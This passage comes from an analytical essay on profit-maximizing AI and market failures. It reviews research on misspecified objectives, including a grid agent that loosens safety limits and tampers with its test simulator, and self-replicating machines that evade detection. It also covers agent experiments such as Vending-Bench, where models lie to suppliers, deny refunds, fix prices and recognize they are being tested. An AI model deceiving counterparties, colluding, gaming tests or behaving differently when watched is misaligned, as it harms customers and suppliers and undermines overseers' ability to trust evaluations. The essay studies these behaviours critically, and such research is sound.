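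Cross and colleagues prove that one wrong value in the objective can produce the worst outcome if people don't consider any state perfect. If they consider several states perfect, the objective has to contain more errors, because it must undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue a terrible one. In a version where states vary continuously, a harmful objective can pass any test that allows some disagreement, however strict.

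These results show that a harmful objective could pass a demanding test, but not how often one would. Few random errors would exaggerate the value of a terrible state, but profit's errors aren't random. Profit overstates the value of a change whenever somebody bears a cost that the firm doesn't pay, and a stronger optimizer is better at finding such changes.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much information a designer would need to provide to make an objective safe. They consider objectives that, like profit, judge a system by outcomes rather than by its actions. In their model, a catastrophe is a result much worse than acting at random would produce.

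In one example, an AI system maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. An incompetent system could not make either change, so the risk in this model grows with ability.

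Marklund and colleagues prove a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the system has to know about. That number can be very large because most of these outcomes will turn out to be unreachable. For a coding system, they suggest that the total could be millions or billions of terabytes.

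The weakest part of the argument is its assumption about learning. In the main theorem, learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other outcome. In a second theorem, the system can generalize within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. People generalize much more broadly. A baker who learns that customers object to chalk in their flour can infer that they would also object to sawdust. If AI systems can learn human values in this way, much less information could be enough.

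The same paper has a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a little information about what people want can produce an objective that improves on the starting point, as long as the system optimizes it only weakly. Developers can weaken optimization by stopping training early or by keeping the system's behavior close to that of an earlier version. In the recommender example, likewise, moderate optimization raises welfare from 16 to 20, but full optimization lowers it to 14.1.

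Cross and colleagues mention another method, called quantilization, in which the system chooses at random from the best-scoring share of its options. Suppose a bakery's system can choose among 1,000 recipes, and the most profitable one is secretly harmful. A system that maximizes profit always chooses that recipe, while one that picks at random from the top 100 chooses it only 1 percent of the time. However, the second system usually earns less, so the bakery may lose out to a rival that maximizes profit.

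### Correcting the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people change the proxy objective while the system runs. At regular intervals, people look at the current state and either update the proxy or switch the system off. When they update it, they choose the J attributes for which one more unit of the budget would add most to welfare.

Welfare then rises in every interval if the system meets two requirements. First, it must not waste resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only when this helps raise an attribute in the proxy. Without this requirement, the system might destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Second, it must work slowly enough that the attributes in the proxy are still the most valuable ones at the next check. The guarantee lasts until the most valuable omitted attribute is worth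 as much as those in the proxy.

Suppose revenue and quality in the recommender example each rise by 1 a week. A supervisor who checks every week can stop the system after four weeks, when welfare peaks at 20. If the supervisor first checks after six weeks, welfare has already risen and fallen back to its starting level of 16.

Another solution is to hold all the omitted attributes constant. Any rise in the proxy is then a rise in welfare, provided the proxy weights its own attributes correctly. But the system has to identify which attributes to leave alone, even though the designer couldn't list them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining this restriction with regular correction would lead to the best feasible state.

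Regulating a firm is like correcting an objective. A tax on smoke, for example, adds something that was missing from the firm's calculation. The analogy also suggests why speed could matter. Suppose inspectors take three months to discover a hidden cut and ban it. If the bakeries find one hidden cut a year, they will be using one about a quarter of the time. If their AI systems find one a month, they will be using about three at any time. The inspectors could offset this by working faster, perhaps with their own AI systems.

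The supervisor in the model is only analogous to a regulator, because it sees the whole state of the world, knows what people value and can change the objective at once. A regulator may need years to gather evidence and pass a rule. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that the system must not interfere with people's ability to correct it, whereas firms often lobby against rules that would cost them money.

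### Christiano's forecast

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that such corrections would eventually stop working. He argued that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick test shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goal.

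He applied this to companies, which he expected to keep delivering value to consumers "as measured by profit". Eventually, he wrote, this would mostly mean "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft". When shareholders tried to use their profits to improve the world, their advisers would manipulate them into falsely believing that they had succeeded.

Christiano expected measures like profit to fail gradually, although the second part of his essay warns that AI systems that seek influence could cause a sudden breakdown. He thought people really would get richer for a while, and would recognize many of the problems and fix them by improving the measures or banning particular abuses. But as the economy grew more complex, people would need AI systems to design the fixes, and those systems would also pursue goals that were easy to measure. A country that slowed down would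 fall behind its rivals. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

Christiano's forecast is hard to test because the essay doesn't give a date for "eventually" or describe what would count as evidence against the forecast. He expects people to get richer at first, so rising living standards fit his forecast as well as they fit a more optimistic one. He also admits that the early stages would look much like existing corporate lobbying. A later reviewer who found the essay valuable agreed with other commenters that it was light on concrete details.

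It is also unclear why AI would help manipulators more than the people who try to stop them. Theft and extortion could be profitable today, but they are limited by police, courts and competitors, which could all use AI too. Christiano answers that the defenders would also have the wrong goals. For instance, a police force that uses AI to reduce complaints might learn to suppress them instead of preventing crimes.

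This answer is stronger in some markets than in others. A food inspector can measure salmonella directly, and better AI would probably make the test cheaper. Nobody has a similar test for whether an advertisement or a financial adviser has left someone with a false belief. Christiano's forecast is therefore more plausible for companies that sell advice, entertainment or political messages than for those that sell food.

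### Machines that copy themselves

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which ordinary competition spreads harmful AI systems. Every firm is a price-taker, and nobody intends harm. The harmful systems arise from small errors in software that copies itself.

In the model, machines use a fixed supply of electricity to produce output, which can be either consumption goods or new machines. Production uses up the machines, so some of the output has to replace them. Suppose 1,000 machines produce 2,000 units of output with the available electricity. People can use 1,000 units to replace the machines and consume the other 1,000, and no other number of machines would leave them more. If 3,000 machines shared the same electricity, they might produce 3,000 units, but all of those would have to replace machines, leaving people nothing to consume.

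Each machine's software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts producing consumption goods, and every copy contains the same software. When each machine makes exactly one copy, the number of machines stays at its best level. Ely and Szentes ask what happens when an error creates a few machines that make slightly more than one copy.

If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine contains, each type of machine has its own price. The extra copies can then have a price of zero, so firms don't give the faulty machines enough electricity to multiply. The first welfare theorem holds, and at suitable prices the efficient outcome is stable. If buyers can't distinguish the machines at all, the faulty ones get as much electricity as the others and multiply faster. The economy still has an efficient equilibrium, but in the only stable equilibrium, machines make only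 more machines.

Ely and Szentes then suppose that buyers receive a signal of how many copies a machine's producer made. Their main result is that zero consumption remains the only stable outcome, however accurate the signal is, unless it is perfect. The proof compares how fast a faulty machine multiplies with how often buyers catch it. A machine that makes h copies multiplies in each round by at least

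h × (the probability that its signal looks normal).

Suppose the signal can be wrong by up to 10 percent either way, with the likelihood of an error falling steadily to zero at that limit. A machine that makes 1 percent too many copies then gives a suspicious signal only about 0.5 percent of the time. Even if firms destroy all its copies whenever this happens, the number of these machines grows by a factor of 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, each round. After 1,000 rounds, the number is about 140 times as large. A more accurate signal would catch this fault more often, but a smaller fault could still spread.

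Profit gives no warning, because competition drives it to zero in both the efficient equilibrium and the one without consumption.

The result depends on errors near the limit being very rare. If every error up to 10 percent were equally likely, the same faulty machine would look suspicious 5 percent of the time. If firms destroyed its copies whenever they caught it, its numbers would change by a factor of 1.01 × 0.95, or about 0.96, and it would die out. The model also assumes that buyers see only one signal for each machine. A manufacturer that kept records on a line of machines for many rounds could average out the errors and discover the 1 percent excess of copies.

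Another objection is that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed. *The Selfish Machine* argues that people can select for obedience and docility, so even a fiercely competitive market need not favor selfish systems. It does accept that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision. But the comparison with farming is reassuring only for traits that people can observe. In Ely and Szentes's model, buyers would reject the faulty machines if they could identify them.

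Few machines build copies of themselves today, though Ely and Szentes note that developers already use AI systems to train other AI systems. Their model is useful mainly as an extreme case of hidden quality, in which good and bad machines sell at the same price, as good and bad used cars do in Akerlof's model.

### Whether most savings are genuine

Optimists argue that none of this matters much in practice, because most ways to raise profit are improvements. A company that uses AI to schedule its deliveries or design a better oven saves money without deceiving anyone, and competition forces it to pass much of the saving on to buyers. William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the value of their innovations seems to support this view.

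However, the productivity figures can't show what share of savings came from cuts in quality that nobody detected. Statisticians measure productivity by comparing what firms produce with what they use, and they can adjust for quality only when they can observe it. If every bakery switched to poor flour and nobody noticed, the figures would show the same gain as they would for a genuine saving. Much of the growth in productivity is still obviously real, since people can see that computers and cars have improved.

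Even if most savings are genuine, buyers don't necessarily gain. Suppose the AI systems in the bread market find ten savings of 20 cents a loaf instead of two savings of $1, and each hidden cut still costs buyers three times what it saves. In thousands of dollars a day:

| Genuine savings | Hidden cuts | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| 9 | 1 | 18 | 14.4 | 32.4 |
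| 8 | 2 | 18 | 10.8 | 28.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 18 | 7.2 | 25.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 18 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

Before the systems arrived, consumer surplus was 12.5 and total surplus was 25. Buyers therefore gain only if at least nine of the ten savings are genuine, and total surplus rises only if at least seven are. The threshold for buyers is lower if hidden cuts do less damage. If each hidden cut saved 20 cents and cost buyers 25 cents, buyers would gain if at least seven of the ten savings were genuine.

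The mix of savings a system chooses can also differ from the mix available. Suppose a bakery could make 90 genuine savings of 5 cents each and 10 hidden cuts that save 10 cents each, but has time for only ten changes. A system that maximizes profit will choose the ten hidden cuts, even though 90 percent of its options were genuine savings. If the genuine savings were larger than the hidden cuts, it would choose only genuine ones.

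There is some reason to expect an AI system to find more hidden cuts than people did. If people haven't made a genuine saving, it is usually because they haven't thought of it. They may not have made a hidden cut for the same reason, but sometimes they thought of it and decided it was wrong, or an employee refused to carry it out. A system that considers only profit would reconsider all of those cuts.

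On the other hand, reputation limits how far a bakery can deceive its customers, who will notice if the bread tastes of sawdust or makes them ill. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the quality of bread can't fall very far before it affects profit. Once a system has made all the cuts it can hide, any further savings have to be genuine. AI could also make cuts harder to hide because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, AI agents might know more about products than human shoppers do.

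The optimistic view is probably right for ordinary goods that people buy often and can judge for themselves. The case for it is much weaker for a nursing home, where patients may never learn that better care was possible, or for a news app that earns money from every extra minute of use. In such markets, an AI system could keep raising profit for years in ways that harm customers without losing their business.

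## Experiments with AI agents told to maximize profit or sales

In the pricing experiments described earlier, AI sellers could only set a price. Researchers have since let language models write advertisements, bargain with suppliers and answer complaints, which gives them many more ways to cheat. The models often do, but the results on how much money they make by cheating are less alarming than the headlines.

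### Training on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. The model acting as seller wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 electronic products, based on their Amazon descriptions. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini from short character sketches, then chose between the two pitches. El and Zou trained the seller to write more pitches like those the majority chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the seller also learned to predict the reasons customers gave. The seller's instructions were to encourage people to buy "while staying true to the provided description".

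The trained and untrained models then competed on 1,024 new products. El and Zou report that sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. Every customer had to buy one of two products, so total sales couldn't rise, and the 6.3 is a gain in market share, in percentage points. The trained Llama model won 56.3 percent of choices, compared with the 50 percent expected if both models were equally persuasive. The 14 percent is a relative increase in the share of pitches that counted as deceptive, which rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, or about three more in every thousand.

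The 6.3-point gain and the 14 percent increase in deception also come from different versions of the model. The first version became only 5.7 percent more deceptive, and the second gained 5.9 points.

To measure deception, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each pitch with the product description and assess whether the pitch recommended, justified or played down conduct that would probably count as unfair or deceptive in commerce. This is an odd test for a pitch that states something false, such as that a watch case is silicone when the description names no material. But GPT-4o's answers matched human judgments on 18 of 20 sales pitches, so the measure seems to work reasonably well.

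The 14 percent increase in deceptive pitches is also noisy. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs it flagged 2.54 percent of pitches from both the untrained Llama model and the version trained with text feedback. The whole increase comes from the other run. The evidence is better in a repeat of the experiment that described customers only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of giving them a biography. There the share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.44 to 3.58 percent, and the share was higher in every run of the trained model than in any run of the untrained one.

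El and Zou ran parallel tests in which models wrote campaign speeches for simulated voters and social media posts for simulated users. For these, "disinformation" meant any number that wasn't in the source text. That catches a model that changes a death toll from 78 to 80, but it misses a lie without a number in it. With text feedback and the original audience:

| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained model | Deception or disinformation before training | After training |
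|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The largest effect is in the last row, where made-up numbers nearly tripled. They also became much more common in Qwen's writing for the second audience. Llama's posts, however, became more accurate while winning more approval. In elections, the share of Qwen's speeches with populist language rose from 27 to 30 percent, but the average rise in disinformation disappeared with the second audience. So training on approval can make a model less honest, but it doesn't do so reliably.

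The sales figures also suggest that deception accounted for little of the increase in sales. Even if each of the three extra deceptive pitches per thousand won over every customer who saw it, instead of half of them, that would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the trained Llama model's share, out of a gain of 5.9. Unless GPT-4o missed a lot of milder exaggeration, nearly all the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps a livelier style. A company could then probably remove the deceptive pitches and keep most of the sales.

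Real people responded much as the simulated ones did. In a survey, 38 people picked the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2 percent). However, they did not buy or receive anything, so they could not find out if a description was false.

The sales test contains only one of the four market failures, hidden quality, since customers can't check the pitch against the product. The social media test adds an unpriced good, the users' attention. The election test involves an externality, because a misled voter helps choose a government for everyone else. El and Zou found that OpenAI's system blocked them from training one of its models on the election task but allowed the sales and social media tasks.

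### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI models on business tasks, built *Vending-Bench 2*, in which a language model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, and handle complaints and refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some deliveries never arrive. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. The model is scored only on its final bank balance, averaged over several runs. In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other.

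The bank balance measures how well a model does in the market, and it counts a refund only as a loss. It doesn't include what customers gain from a well-stocked vending machine with low prices, although a model that keeps its machine that way will usually sell more.

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon to study 20 commercial models in a simulation of this kind, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes their working paper, which was still under peer review. Some agents worked alone and others shared a market with three rivals. The agents were told to maximize profit over the year, and their instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

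Some agents denied refunds by calling a defect normal product variation, and some cited company policies that didn't exist. In one market, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one discovered that another was undercutting the agreed prices.

The agents paid $2 a day to operate, or $730 a year, which was more than they started with. They also paid for the text they generated, including their own reasoning. Some at first weighed each refund request but later dismissed most of them, often without reviewing them. A company that understaffs its complaints department saves money in the same way. The seller pays for the time spent considering a complaint, but the customer bears most of the cost of a wrong decision.

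Soltes says the misconduct was deliberate, and the agents' written reasoning supports him in the cases he describes. The article mentions a "broad pattern" but gives no rates of refused refunds or price-fixing. Its examples show that these models can do these things, but we can't tell from them how often a typical model does.

Both versions of the simulation have hidden quality, because a customer can't tell before paying whether a snack will be defective or whether the seller will refund it. When several agents share a location, they can gain market power by agreeing on prices. The simulation has no externalities like oven smoke, because the machines have no neighbors, and the business doesn't use up any unpriced good.

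### Profit and misconduct in 2026

Andon has tested most of the major models released in 2026. The balances below are for a model running a machine alone, while the conduct comes from both versions and some of Andon's other business simulations:

| Model | Month | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers and about a refund, fixed prices |
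| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds, fixed prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Less than Opus 4.7 | Fixed prices, but less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Less than Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, fixed prices |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | $9,619 | Fixed prices, paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | $11,182 | Lied to suppliers, ignored refund requests, fixed prices |
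| GPT-6 Sol | September | $14,428 | Kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | September | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers |

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes the GPT models and xAI makes Grok. The table doesn't show that worse conduct brings higher profit. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors and earned much less, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) attributes the poor result mostly to bad management. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' even after sales had stopped. Fixing any of these mistakes would have helped customers or left them no worse off.

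Opus 4.8 also paid its suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7 did, perhaps partly because it was honest with them. Lying can get a buyer a lower price. For example, Opus 4.6 got a 40 percent price cut after falsely telling one supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, according to Claude World.

Fable 5 misbehaved more than Opus 4.8 but earned less than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally likely to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, but the share of its emails in which it tried to coordinate was also more than twice as high. In the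 Arena, it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which never accepted an offer to fix prices.

GPT-5.5 had already beaten Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena in April. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Sam Altman said that GPT-5.5 used clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman runs the company that makes GPT-5.5, so he isn't neutral, but Andon's June results fit his account.

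Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that in the September tests, none of the three models colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented terms it had already agreed to. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The winner was dishonest this time, since GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and kept goods without paying for them.

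When an agent lies to a supplier about a rival's quote, the supplier can't verify it, and the lie moves money from the supplier to the agent. This is a different wrong from cheating a customer, since customers may even gain if the agent passes on some of the saving. The longer-run harm is that once suppliers expect buyers to invent quotes, an honest buyer can't use a real one, which is the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market.

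### Which model won in July

Opus 5's average balance of $11,182 came from a simulation without rivals, as Andon Labs' leaderboard shows, so collusion can't have contributed to it. Some reports in the summer of 2026 gave the impression that Opus 5 had beaten other AI models by cheating. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), for instance, attributes the $11,182 to a competitive simulation. The score was a record at the time, but in September GPT-6 Astra led the same leaderboard with $15,515.

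TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the July Arena with about $7,400. Opus 5 was second with about $7,000, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was third with about $3,200.

Sol also behaved badly. According to Inc. Russia, it persuaded the other two agents to sell drinks for at least $2.15 a bottle, which cost them $1.50. As soon as they agreed, Sol lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and Opus 5 matched the new price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus 5 for breaking the agreement.

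Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six Arena runs. It broke 11 agreements, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Customers benefit when a cartel falls apart, so they were hurt by the agreements the agents kept, although press accounts list the broken ones alongside Opus 5's other misconduct. Opus 5's wholesale business was a greater threat to competition than its broken agreements. It sold goods to its rivals, gave discounts only to those who charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war against those who refused.

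### What refusing refunds was worth

Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over the six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty.

Opus 5 saved little by refunding less than Sol. Sol's refunds averaged $109 a run and Opus 5's averaged $1.42, so matching Sol would have cost Opus 5 about $108 a run, or 1.5 percent of its final balance of about $7,000. This estimate is rough because the two may not have received the same complaints. But even if Opus 5 had owed and paid four times as much as Sol, or about $437 a run, the refunds would have been only 6 percent of its balance, and it would still have finished second, behind Sol and far ahead of Kimi K3.

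A few hundred dollars could have mattered more on the leaderboard for models running alone, where Opus 5 beat Opus 4.7's record by only $245. But the two averages each have a margin of error of more than $1,000, so it isn't clear that Opus 5 was ahead. Opus 4.7 had also denied refunds.

Opus 4.6 may have saved more by avoiding refunds. It wrote in its end-of-year notes that this strategy had "saved hundreds of dollars over the year", when its balance was $8,018. A 40 percent price cut from a supplier on $1,000 worth of stock saves $400 in a single order. If dishonesty made an important difference to any of these balances, it was probably dishonesty toward suppliers.

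The models could also have made a lot of money honestly. Epoch AI reports Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. A model would gain far more by stocking the right goods and buying them from the right suppliers than it could save on refunds.

Refund refusals harm customers and may continue as models improve. A customer who is denied a $2 refund they are owed loses $2 whether the seller is rich or poor. A system built to maximize only its balance has a reason to refuse that refund however much it has already earned, just as a bakery's system would use a dirtier fuel to save one cent a loaf.

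### When people hand over the goal

Researchers gave the vending machine agents their goal. In a business, a manager would set the goal, and how the manager does so may affect how much cheating takes place. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes 13 studies, published in *Nature* in 2025, in which Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues tested more than 8,000 people.

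In the main task, people saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more for higher numbers. When they reported it themselves, 95 percent were honest. Others had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

| How people instructed the machine | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for what to report after each roll | about 75% |
| Chose honest or dishonest examples for it to learn from | about half |
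| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

Between a third and a half of the people who used the dial cheated as much as they could. Cheating was probably easier for them because they never had to tell the machine to lie, whereas someone who writes a rule has to state that a two should become a six.

This experiment differs from a business because the only way to raise profit from a die roll is to cheat. Anyone who turns the dial toward profit is therefore choosing to cheat, whereas a bakery owner who asks for more profit may be thinking of a better oven. For this reason, we can't infer from the figure of 84 percent or more how many managers would knowingly accept fraud. The result does suggest that many people are willing to benefit from dishonesty as long as they don't have to ask for it explicitly, and an instruction to maximize profit lets them avoid asking.

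GPT-4 was also more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat in these experiments. When told to cheat fully in the die-roll task, human agents complied 42 percent of the time and GPT-4 complied 93 percent. In a game about reporting income for tax, the figures were 26 and 61 percent. The humans could earn a bonus for doing what the other person wanted, so many of them gave up money to stay honest. A dishonest manager has to worry that employees will refuse in the same way. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more often.

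In the die-roll task, as in a market with hidden quality, the person who pays can't see what they are paying for, though the task itself isn't a market. Tax evasion is closer to an externality, because other taxpayers have to make up the lost revenue.

### How far the results apply to real businesses

Defenders of the models say that they were only playing the game as instructed. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company's tests, quotes the Arena instructions given to Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. Those instructions threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, and a person given such an instruction might also conclude that anything was allowed. This defense is somewhat persuasive for the Arena. It is less persuasive for the Harvard study, whose instructions didn't ask agents to cut corners, and it doesn't apply to El and Zou, who told their models to be truthful.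 El and Zou's models were also the most honest, at least in sales, so the wording of instructions may matter a lot.

Of the safeguards that Köbis and colleagues tried, a simple line in the user's instructions explicitly forbidding cheating in that task worked best. General appeals to ethics did less. TechRepublic describes a separate test in which telling models not to coerce anyone reduced their worst behavior when they managed other AI systems. A useful next experiment would be to add a ban on lying, price-fixing and refusing valid refunds to Vending-Bench and measure how much it lowers the final balance. Judging by the refund figures, the refund rule would cost very little.

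However, a ban has to be specific, so whoever writes it must anticipate the abuse. Neither a manager nor a researcher is likely to have thought to ban hiding duplicate shipments.

The models also often realize they are in a simulation. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and later in the same run considered proposing it as a form of market stabilization. In another passage, it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. If a model cheats only because it believes nobody will be hurt, its conduct in Vending-Bench may be weak evidence of how it would treat real customers.

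Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, replied that people can usually tell a game from real life, while nobody has shown that current models can. That seems a good reason to take the results seriously, but not to treat the misconduct rates as predictions. A model might also behave better when it suspects a test than it would in a real business. When Opus 4.8 turned down unethical options, it seemed to Andon to be reasoning about the risk of punishment rather than ethics.

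A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort its profits. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (November 2026), a Chinese news report, described how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it finished twelfth. As models learn more about Vending-Bench, its scores will become a worse measure of how well or how honestly they would run a business.

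Enforcement in the simulation was also weaker than in most real markets. Agents in the July Arena could report each other to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and management never intervened. Real companies that fix prices risk prosecution, and Opus 4.8's caution suggests that the threat of a penalty can change what a model does. But penalties deter only misconduct that somebody is likely to detect. Fable 5 was willing to lie to suppliers and fix prices, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon tried to induce it. Andon tentatively suggests that the model avoided what was easy to catch rather than what did the most harm.

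Finally, simulated customers can't sue or warn their friends. In the Arena they almost always buy whatever is cheapest, so a seller that ignores refund requests apparently loses no later sales. A real shop with regular customers would lose sales over time, as a bakery would once its customers discovered the poor flour. But the Arena's machines stand on a busy tourist street in San Francisco, where real customers might never come back either, and few people would sue over a $2 drink.

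## AI agents that buy on people's behalf

The proof of the first welfare theorem assumes that people buy the best bundle they can afford, so anything they would like better must cost more. When an AI agent does the shopping, the theorem holds only if the agent chooses what is best for the person it shops for. Companies already sell such agents. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, which clicks and types in a web browser as a person would.

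### What a good shopping agent could fix

An agent that reads every contract and compares every offer would reduce several market failures. In the earlier hotel example, hotels hid the price of extras when 60 percent of guests overlooked them, but not when 40 percent did. If a third of the careless guests used agents that read the small print, hotels would stop hiding the price. Even the careless guests without agents would then pay $100 instead of $108.

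Agents could also pool what customers learn about quality. Suppose customers discovered a bakery's switch to poor flour after a day instead of a month. For each loaf it used to sell daily, the bakery would gain $1 on the first day and lose $2.50 every day after that. The switch would be unprofitable even for an owner who planned to sell the bakery within a week.

Hadfield and Koh add that agents with low search costs can reduce market power, because customers can easily look elsewhere when a seller charges too much. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models a shopping platform with two products and finds that if both prices fall when an AI agent takes over the buying, every consumer is at least as well off as before. An assistant that only recommends products can leave a consumer worse off even when prices fall, because it can show her a new comparison that leads her to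 a worse purchase.

### Mistaken purchases and misleading prices

Nobody can tell an agent everything they want, just as no contract can cover everything that might happen. The agent has to fill the gaps, and Hadfield and Koh describe two kinds of harm that result when it guesses wrong. At given prices, people end up with worse bundles of goods than they could have afforded, as if they had made the mistakes themselves. The mistakes can also change total demand, so that prices no longer reflect how much people want one thing compared with another.

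According to Hadfield and Koh, agents' mistakes don't distort prices if the mistakes are independent and average to zero, and if markets are so large that each consumer has little effect on them. In the bread market, suppose every buyer's agent misjudges the value of a loaf by $2, with a random half guessing too high and the other half too low. At $7, some people who value a loaf at $7 to $9 go without, and an equal number who value one at $5 to $7 buy it by mistake. Total demand doesn't change, so the price stays at $7. But 1,000 loaves a day go to the wrong people, which costs buyers $2,000 a day.

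Now suppose all the agents use the same model and make the same mistake. In thousands of loaves and thousands of dollars a day, with consumer surplus measured by what bread is really worth to people:

| Agents' mistakes | Price | Loaves | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Independent, half $2 too high and half $2 too low | $7 | 5 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 23 |
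| All $2 too high | $8 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| All $2 too low | $6 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Even if the shared mistake is equally likely to be high or low, and so averages to zero over time, the price is wrong by $1 on any given day. Total surplus is still higher than with independent mistakes, because the bread goes to the people who value it most. Hadfield and Koh's conditions therefore keep prices accurate without protecting buyers from their own agents' mistakes.

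A wrong price can mislead a bakery deciding whether to build another oven. It also affects people who shop for themselves. If half the townspeople use agents that all guess $2 too high, the price rises to $7.50, and the other half lose about $1,190 a day despite making no mistake.

Having more buyers helps only if their agents' mistakes are at least partly independent. If each of N agents is off by $2 and any two agents' mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the typical size of the average mistake (its standard deviation) is

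2 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N) dollars.

If the mistakes are independent, ρ is zero and the average mistake is about $1 for four buyers and 2 cents for 10,000. If ρ is 0.25, the average mistake never falls below $1, however many buyers the town has.

Agents that share a model can still make different mistakes. An agent may misunderstand Ann's instructions in one way and Ben's in another, and those mistakes can cancel. But a tendency to overrate familiar brands would affect both in the same direction. The more mistakes come from the model rather than the instructions, the closer ρ is to one.

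A shared agent can also break the condition that no buyer affects the price. If one company's agent bought all the town's bread, it could hold back purchases just as the bread cartel holds back sales. By buying only 3,333 loaves a day at $5.33, it would raise consumer surplus from $12,500 to $16,667 but cut the bakeries' profit to $5,556. Total surplus would fall by $2,778, the same amount as under the cartel. The townspeople would gain only if the company used its buying power on their behalf.

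### Mistakes that lower prices

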